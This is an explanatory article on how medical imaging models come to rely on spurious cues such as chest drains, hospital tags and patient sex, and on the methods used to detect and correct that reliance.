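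If a model's answer changes when a suspected cue is added to or removed from an image, this is the most direct evidence that the model uses the cue, because everything else in the image stays the same. But a model can also change its answer because an added object is unfamiliar, as Nauta and colleagues suspected when they added colour patches to images. They compared the suspect model with one trained without the cue, which helps to separate the two effects. If the answers don't change, the model probably doesn't respond to that form of the cue, but it could still rely on a different cue.

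### Testing on other patients

External validation can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess the cue, but it requires confirmed diagnoses from another hospital. A drop in performance there doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, since the patients may be harder to diagnose or the labels may follow different rules. A good result doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the same cue may be present at the new hospital, as with chest drains, or the model may do badly on one group of patients despite a good average.

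*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much average accuracy can hide such failures. The team trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to recognise whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC. Models that were more accurate on the original collections were generally more accurate on MIMIC too (correlation 0.86). Many researchers have taken this pattern as a sign that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

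The team's method, OODSelect, searches the new images for a subset on which models that are more accurate on the original images tend to be less accurate. It gives each new image a weight between 0 and 1, then gradually adjusts the weights to minimize the correlation between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the subset, while keeping the subset at a chosen size. The researchers then check the result on models that were not used in the search. They found a subset of 55,000 MIMIC images, 77% of the total, in which the correlation was −0.60.

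An invented example with two models shows how the average can point one way and most of the patients the other:

| Accuracy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 80% | 85% |
| New hospital, 77% of patients | 72% | 70% |
| New hospital, other 23% | 60% | 80% |
| New hospital, all patients | 69% | 72% |

A hospital that picked model B for its better average would get the worse model for 77% of its patients. However, the correlation indicates which models do worse on the subset but not by how much, and here the difference is only two percentage points.

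The algorithm looks for reversals and might always find them, so other subsets are a useful comparison. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero among the images that models most often got wrong, so difficult images or faulty labels don't explain the result. The better models might also have diagnosed disease more readily, which would make them worse on healthy patients. But normal X-rays made up almost the same share of the algorithm's subset (39%) as of the whole collection (38%), which counts against this explanation.

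*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), MIT's account of the study, quotes researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The range covers several datasets, from object recognition in sketches (6%) to chest X-rays (75%). For cancer in tissue slides, the figures were about 25% at one hospital and 40% at another. "Worst" is a strong word for these subsets, because the researchers counted any with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which shows a tendency for the ranking to reverse rather than a complete reversal.

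According to Salaudeen and colleagues, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The subset on which they did worse also differed from the full collection in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as chest drains. These differences can help researchers look for the cue the models relied on, but they don't identify it. Finding such subsets requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which few hospitals could do, but the researchers have published the subsets they found.

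### Saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps (also called heat maps) reveal shortcuts. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after planting a cue in one class of images. The cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They compared the resulting maps using a similarity score, on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

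When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps were fairly similar to a map showing only the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method. But the maps also highlighted the tag for models that ignored it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

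Someone who doesn't know about the cue may only look at images without it. On hand X-rays without the cue, three of the four methods produced maps for the shortcut model that were only weakly similar to those for the normal model (0.35 to 0.39). But a developer with a single model has no normal model to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues.

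Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a model that used a shortcut was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it was 3, which is neutral, so the explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible cues and saw scores for how strongly the model depended on named concepts, such as stripes.

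### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares heat maps from three models: the suspect model, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The researchers divide every image into regions, rank the regions by their importance on each model's heat maps, and take each region's median rank over all test images. Then they calculate how closely the suspect model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after adjusting for the reference model's ranking.

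They tested this on chest X-rays with a very strong planted correlation. Of 10,000 training images, only 50 broke the rule that women had an effusion and men did not. The adjusted correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. But a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the first network's features almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.92 for the most skewed data and 0.91 for balanced data. This supports Glocker and colleagues' argument that a model can encode an attribute without using it.

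A high OSCAR score means the suspect model and the attribute model depend on the same parts of the image, but they may use different features there, as the glaucoma example shows. The method also works only for a recorded attribute, and it needs enough exceptions to train a balanced reference model. A developer with that data can also measure worst-group accuracy directly, so OSCAR's main benefit is showing where in the image the cue may be.

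### Finding the component that reads the text

Some researchers look for the part of a network that processes a cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches. Its *attention heads* determine how much information to take from each patch. In one chest X-ray, one of the network's 144 heads took 35% of its information from a single patch, which contained text in the corner of the image. In 123 of 200 X-rays, this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much weight per patch as the centre.

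When the researchers covered the corner with a plain grey square, the head gave the corner even more weight, probably because the square stood out. When they filled it with realistic texture instead, the head's weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images, so the head was responding to the text. Testing a model by covering part of an image can therefore mislead if the cover itself stands out.

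However, this network had been trained only on everyday photographs, not for diagnosis, so the head was not yet part of a shortcut. The researchers then disabled the same head in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed the diagnosis in 5% of images, about equally often whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Disabling three such heads changed the diagnosis in 10% of images, again with no clear difference between the two kinds of image.

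Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text, and that testing a model's outputs can't reveal the problem. But the result could equally mean that the diagnoses don't depend on the text, which is a simpler explanation. A better way to decide between the two would be to remove the text from the images and check whether the diagnoses change.

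Combining several detectors can reduce false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* describes a test of 12 methods for finding shortcuts in a model's features. Three of them falsely detected a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree would have prevented these false alarms, but it would also have missed a weak planted effect that only five methods detected. Like the robustness index for tissue slides, these methods measure what a model's features contain, so even unanimous agreement would not prove that the diagnosis depends on that information.

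### Which tests would find a chest drain?

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects collapsed lungs, and the model relies on chest drains without anyone knowing it. The tests would probably give these results:

| Test | Would it expose the drain? |
|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Yes, if somebody has recorded which patients have a drain |
| Shuffling the pixels | Probably not, because a thin tube changes few pixels |
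| Hiding the lungs | Perhaps, if enough of the tube remains visible outside the mask |
| Editing the drain in or out | Yes, if the edit looks realistic |
| Average AUC at another hospital | No, because doctors there use drains too |
| OODSelect | Perhaps, if some models rely on drains more than others |
| Saliency maps | Perhaps, but a highlighted drain may be a false alarm |
| AUC for patients without a drain | Yes, although smaller collapses could also explain a low result |

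The most effective tests all require someone to suspect the drain first. A radiologist could identify it as a possible shortcut by reviewing the model's errors, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem. The hospital could then label the drains in its test images and compare the model's sensitivity for patients with and without one. If sensitivity is much lower without a drain, digitally removing the drain from the other patients' images would help to show why. The edit doesn't change the size of the collapse, so a lower score would suggest that the model was relying on the drain.

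The number of untreated patients limits how precisely sensitivity can be estimated. If the model finds 30 of 50 untreated collapsed lungs, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. A hospital may need several years of records to collect 50 such cases.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts have published joint guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. In Ong Ly and colleagues' summary, the fourth principle is that training and test sets should not overlap, and that developers should consider how the data and where they were acquired might affect the results. Under another principle, developers should consider important subgroups and possible confounders when planning tests. These principles are only recommendations, and in 2024 the FDA did not require external validation. Randomly splitting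 one hospital's patients into training and test sets avoids overlap, but shortcuts specific to that hospital remain in both sets.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Test data must sufficiently represent the people on whom the system will be used and reflect the setting, but the act does not explicitly require a test at a hospital that supplied no training data. Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply to medical devices only from August 2027.

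How well such rules protect patients depends on which subgroups a developer thinks to check. A developer who compares results by sex and age, but never labels which X-rays show a chest drain, will not learn how often the model misses an untreated collapsed lung.

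## Can reliance on shortcuts be removed, and at what cost?

Suppose a hospital's tests show that a model relies on chest drains. The model's developers can change the training data, the training objective, the features the network extracts from an image, or only the last step of the finished model. Most of these remedies require a label for the cue, here a record of which X-rays show a drain.

### Changing the training data

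A cue that is independent of the label in the training data can't predict the label by itself. Developers can create this independence by *reweighting*, which makes some cases count more than others in the loss:

weight = (share of cases with this label × share with this cue value) / share with both

In the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays, 200 patients have a collapsed lung and 200 have a drain. The weights are:

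| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 180 patients × 0.22 = 40 | 20 patients × 8 = 160 |
| No drain | 20 patients × 8 = 160 | 780 patients × 0.82 = 640 |

The weighted disease rate is now 20% both with and without a drain. But the 40 patients who contradict the shortcut carry 32% of the total weight, so a mistake in one of their labels counts as eight mistakes.

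*Rebalancing* achieves the same by repeating rare cases or discarding common ones. Discarding loses a lot of data, since keeping 20 patients from each cell would leave 80 of the 1,000, but it can still be the better choice. Puli and colleagues point out that when a linear model can classify every training case correctly, reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution as ordinary training, because that solution requires a margin of at least 1 for every case regardless of its weight. Discarding cases can lead to a different solution, although a model trained on fewer cases overfits more easily.

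Rebalancing has worked well in medical images. In the benchmark study *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert X-rays selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. When they reversed this link in the test images, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.46. Rebalancing the training data by repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis raised it to 0.84. It also raised the AUC on CheXpert's standard test set from 0.79 to 0.88.

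Developers can also remove the cue from the images. Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes a side marker, but not the scanner's contrast or a drain that crosses the lung. Cropping can also introduce a cue, as in the glaucoma experiment, where slightly larger visible areas revealed the diagnosis. Even when the cue is removed from the training images, the model may still rely on it to some extent. After Nauta and colleagues removed the colour patches from their training images and retrained the network, added patches still misled it often, though less often than before.

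The most direct remedy is to collect cases that break the correlation. For chest drains, a hospital may already have such cases: X-rays taken before doctors inserted the drain, and X-rays taken after the lung re-expanded but with the drain still in place. Müller and Berens cite DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 work as evidence that avoiding confounders when assembling a dataset can improve results on outside data, even if the dataset is smaller. But when tumour biomarkers nearly always occur together, there may be too few cases of one without the other to collect.

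### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

min over f of max over λ of Σ λ_g · L_g(f)

L_g(f) is the average loss of model f in group g, such as untreated patients with a collapsed lung. The weights λ_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If four groups start with 25% each and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, one step of size 1 raises the last group's weight to 42%.

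Groups can also be defined without images. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) defines them by which combination of tests doctors ordered, since the share of patients who get each combination may change as clinical practice changes. The method is useful here because it doesn't assume that these shares will stay the same as in training.

Group DRO is less reliable when groups are small. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a task whose training data contained five scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma. A network can memorise five scans, which brings their loss close to zero even though the network still fails on new patients. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, meaning a penalty on large network weights. On small datasets, nearly all the group weight can instead end up on one hard group. The 2026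 paper adds a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality.

Group DRO also requires somebody to label the cue in the training images. Two-stage methods try to avoid this. *Just Train Twice* first trains an ordinary model, which is likely to learn the shortcut, and then trains a second model with extra weight on the cases that the first one got wrong. In the drain archive, a first model that had learned only the drain would misclassify the 20 untreated patients and the 20 healthy patients with a drain, which are the cases that need more weight. If the first model has memorised those cases, however, it makes no errors on them and they get no extra weight. A correct prediction on a mislabelled image also counts as an error, so the method would upweight mislabelled images too.

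The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues need neither cue labels nor a second model. One version equals the log-loss for margins up to a chosen value u, and for any larger margin m it equals the log-loss at 2u − m. With u = 3, the loss rises from 0.05 at a margin of 3 to 0.31 at a margin of 5, the same as at a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes all margins towards 3. Suppose the stable feature contributes a to the margin and the cue contributes b. The margin is then a + b where the cue matches the label and a − b where it doesn't. Unless the model memorises the exceptions, it can make these margins equal only by reducing b to zero.

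Puli and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task and on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. They first chose each method's settings using a validation set with cue labels, then repeated the comparison without any cue labels:

| | Hair colour, cue labels for tuning | Hair colour, no cue labels | Birds, cue labels for tuning | Birds, no cue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
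| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Margin control | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |

Just Train Twice helped little here, and it made results worse on the hair-colour task when there were no cue labels to tune it with. It also took two to six times as long per pass through the data. All four versions of margin control beat ordinary training on every dataset tested, though these results are averages of two runs.

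None of those datasets was medical. On X-rays, margin control would still not discourage a model from using a chest drain that adds information about the label, for example when the lung collapse is too small to see.

### Removing the cue from the features

A more ambitious approach is to train a network whose features contain no trace of the cue. In *adversarial removal*, a second classifier predicts the cue from the features, and the network trains on

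disease loss − λ × cue loss.

Training adjusts the second classifier's weights to lower the cue loss and adjusts the features to raise it. λ sets the importance of removing the cue relative to diagnosing the disease.

A related approach, *disentanglement*, splits the features into two parts, z₁ for predicting the disease and z₂ for predicting the cue. Training adds a penalty for any dependence between them, for instance λ times their *mutual information*, which is zero only if knowing one part reveals nothing about the other. An extra network has to estimate mutual information by learning to tell whether a given z₁ and z₂ come from the same patient. *Distance correlation* takes less computation and measures whether patients who are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂.

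Müller and Berens compared these methods on the effusion task and on detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial filter. The table gives the AUC after they reversed the link between cue and disease. It also shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the features meant for effusion (chance is 50%).

| Method | Effusion, AUC | Drusen, AUC | Sex recognised from effusion features | Training time for effusion |
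|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 min |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 min |

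For effusion, no technique clearly beat simple rebalancing. For drusen, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, though the AUC for rebalancing alone varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.09). A fourth technique, based on maximum mean discrepancy, did worse. Used alone on effusion, it lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.74 even in a test where sex and diagnosis were unrelated.

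Sex could still be predicted from the rebalanced network's features 67% of the time, yet the network diagnosed effusion as well as the networks whose features barely revealed sex. This is further evidence that a model can encode a cue without relying on it, so removing the cue completely may be unnecessary.

Distance correlation probably failed without rebalancing because the penalty conflicted with the task. When sex matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, a network that detects every effusion correctly can also predict sex 95% of the time. Penalising any dependence between the two parts therefore penalises accurate diagnosis. Rebalancing removes this conflict by removing the correlation between sex and effusion. Adversarial removal has the same problem. Its results on the X-rays got worse once the correlation rose above 90%, but with rebalancing they stayed stable up to 98%.

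The benefits also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with the disease. For drusen, they became visible only when the cue matched the disease in about 90% of training images, whereas for effusion several methods already helped at 70–85%. The networks were unusual in compressing each image into four numbers, two for the disease and two for the cue. Larger sets of features leave more room for information about the cue to remain.

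### Removing one cue at a time

All of those experiments involved a single known cue. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual-information method to several. In one experiment, sex and age group each matched the effusion diagnosis in 90% of the training X-rays. These were the accuracies in detecting effusion:

| Method | Both links reversed | No links |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.6% | 64.0% |
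| Removing either sex or age (average) | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| Removing both with MIMM-X | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Rebalancing for both | 70.3% | 76.4% |

Removing one cue helped only a little because the other still predicted the label. In principle, removing a cue can also make the model rely more on the one that remains, as when Scimeca and colleagues removed colour and their networks relied on size instead. Müller and Berens mention the same risk for the COVID-19 models, which could use side markers, image borders and the patient's position.

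Rebalancing again did about as well as MIMM-X, the more elaborate method. In telling older from younger people on brain scans, it did better than MIMM-X when the cues were uninformative (87.3% compared with 82.6%). But it had to repeat so many rare combinations that its training set became more than three times as large. The number of combinations doubles with every two-valued cue, so some combinations eventually have no examples to repeat. MIMM-X avoids this problem but still requires developers to name every cue in advance.

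### Removing the hospital from tissue features

In pathology, the cue is usually the medical centre, which is easy to label because every slide comes with a record of its origin. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, left the foundation models unchanged and used adversarial training to fit a small adaptor on top of them that removes information about the hospital. The task was to distinguish two types of cancer in 4,029 patches from 80 breast cancer slides, 20 from each of four hospitals. For the model UNI, the AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUC for the type of cancer fell from 0.98 to 0.96, a change smaller than the variation between runs. For Phikon-v2, the hospital remained recognisable after the correction, with an AUC of 0.76.

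Zhang did not test the adaptor on slides from a fifth hospital. The experiment therefore shows that the adaptor made the hospital harder to recognise and barely worsened the diagnosis, but not that it made the diagnosis more reliable at other hospitals.

A cue may also remain in a network when a classifier fails to detect it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to erase the background from the middle layers of a network that classified birds. Afterwards, a linear classifier could hardly detect the background (AUC 0.59), but a more flexible one still could (above 0.98). Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect it again. In another experiment, a penalty on one fixed direction in the features led the network to encode the background in a different direction. Recalculating the direction during training largely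 solved this.

Filiot and colleagues retrained the pathology models themselves, and their results are more encouraging because none of the five Dutch centres in their lymph-node test had contributed to the retraining. On those images, Phikon-v2's robustness index rose from 0.02 to 0.70, while that of an older model, Phikon, rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's features clustered by centre and not by whether a patch contained cancer, and retraining reversed this.

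On average, the retraining didn't make the features less useful for other tasks, although De Jong and colleagues had expected removing information about the centre to damage the disease features. On 63 slide-level tasks, including grading tumours and predicting survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. The paper's headline figure of a 43% gain in performance refers to the models' positions in a ranking, so it makes a small improvement look large.

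### Repairing a finished model

Retraining a large network is expensive, and many hospitals have access only to its features. Developers can instead freeze the rest of the network and train a new last layer on a small dataset in which the cue and the label are unrelated. This works if the network has learned the stable feature but gives it too little weight.

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen tested this on collapsed lungs and chest drains. They compared untreated patients with a collapsed lung to patients who had a drain but no collapse. The ordinary network's AUC for these patients was 0.23, which means that in 77% of pairs it rated the patient without a collapse as more likely to have one. The researchers then averaged this AUC with the AUC for patients who fit the shortcut, using a type of mean that stays low if either value is low. Ordinary training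 scored 0.37, and refitting the last layer scored 0.56.

Their own method scored 0.73 without any retraining. It recalibrates patients with and without a drain separately, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. Suppose 75% of training patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without one. The model gives a patient with a drain a 60% risk and a patient without one a 40% risk. To convert both to a disease rate of 50%, the hospital divides the first patient's odds by three and multiplies the second's by three. The risks become 33% and 67%, which reverses the order of the two patients, something that recalibrating everyone together could not have done.

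The correction lowered the AUC for patients who fit the shortcut from 0.995 to 0.73. Little of that drop was a real loss, because the network had reached the higher figure by recognising the drain. But 0.73 is modest, so the network may have learned the appearance of a collapsed lung less well than it could have. The method also requires a person or another model to determine whether each new X-ray shows a drain.

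### Letting a language model find the cue

Fel and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the cue instead. Their 1,152 training X-rays showed either a collapsed lung with a drain or neither. With no exceptions at all, reweighting, group DRO and Just Train Twice have nothing to work with. The correction had four steps:

1. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's features as many simpler ones of which only a few are active at a time, produced 12,288 features. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung.
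2. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 looked at what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10 for how spurious it seemed. It had no drain labels. High scores went to features for drains, heart-monitor leads and text at the image border.
3. The researchers compared images in which these features were strong with images in which they were weak. The average difference gave a direction v in the original features.
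4. They trained a new last layer with weights w, adding the penalty λ(w·v)² to the loss. If w·v is zero, moving an image's features along v doesn't change the diagnosis.

The best versions penalised several directions at once, because drains vary in position and there were other cues. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced training data. Several of the corrected models matched or exceeded 56.0%.

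That standard is low, however, because flipping a coin would be right 50% of the time in every group. Each group in the test also had only 25 patients, so the 95% confidence interval for 56% runs from about 37% to 73%. The process still used cue labels, since the researchers needed drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they calculated the directions, and to choose the settings. The experiment does show that a language model can identify a plausible shortcut among a network's features without a list of possible shortcuts, which could save a radiologist some of the search.

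### The cost of labels and tuning

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations, a situation they consider typical of medicine. Four needed labels for the cue. The researchers tried to obtain these automatically by grouping a model's heat maps by similarity, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. The fifth method, which needed no such labels, was the most consistent. It generates altered images that would change the model's answer and adds them to the training data.

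Every method also has settings, such as λ, that somebody has to choose. If a fifth of the drain archive is set aside for this, it will contain about four untreated patients with a collapsed lung. With four patients, the measured accuracy for this group can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so the result for a single patient can determine which version of the model a hospital uses. Choosing by average accuracy instead favours versions that rely on the shortcut.

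Published comparisons give little guidance on which method to choose. Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking between freezing a medical foundation model, retraining part of it and retraining all of it. Only 10 of the 705 studies they reviewed reported on calibration or uncertainty. A correction tuned at one hospital may also work less well at another, as with the fairness corrections.

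### When should a model ignore a cue?

Making a model's output independent of a cue is called *invariance*. Whether it is desirable depends on why the cue and the disease occur together, which a causal diagram can show. An arrow means that one thing influences another:

| Diagram | Example | Should the model ignore the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| cue ← ward → disease | The look of a portable X-ray, and pneumonia | Yes, because another hospital may use the machine for other patients |
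| cue → disease | Heart failure, and pleural effusion | No, because heart failure causes effusions everywhere |
| disease → doctor's decision → cue | Collapsed lung, and a chest drain | Yes, if the model is for patients whom doctors have not yet treated |

Deciding whether to remove a cue requires tracing every path between it and the disease and asking whether each will still hold for the patients on whom doctors will use the model. The model should ignore the cue if none of the paths will hold, but removing a cue whose paths will all hold discards medical evidence. Kim and colleagues saw this when they removed heart failure from X-ray features, which reduced the AUC for other findings 12 times as much as removing race did.

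Whether to remove a shortcut can depend on the model's purpose. A hospital that wants to count the collapsed lungs in its archive can reasonably use a model that relies on chest drains. Age is harder to handle because it raises the risk of many diseases everywhere but often also affects which patients a particular hospital admits. Making the model fully invariant to age would remove both effects, so it is better to correct the age mix in the training data.

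Even when a model should ignore a cue, developers can require the wrong kind of invariance. Suppose 40% of patients with portable X-rays have pneumonia, compared with 10% of other patients. A perfect model would flag 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, so its output would depend on the machine. Forcing it to flag equal shares of both groups would create errors. In the first diagram, the signs of pneumonia depend on the ward only through the disease, so scores should not depend on the machine among sick patients, or among healthy ones. Kina and Petersen built this requirement into a training penalty that compares the average scores of patients with and without a drain, separately for the sick and the healthy.

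For chest drains, even this requirement may be too strict. Doctors are more likely to insert a drain when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is easier to see:

drain ← size of the collapse → visible signs in the lung

Among sick patients, those with a drain should therefore get higher scores on average, even from a model that uses only the lung. A penalty that equalises the scores would make the model less sensitive to the size of the collapse. Training on pairs of X-rays, each an original and a copy with the drain digitally removed, avoids this problem. The collapse is identical in both images, so the model can learn to ignore the drain while still using the lung.
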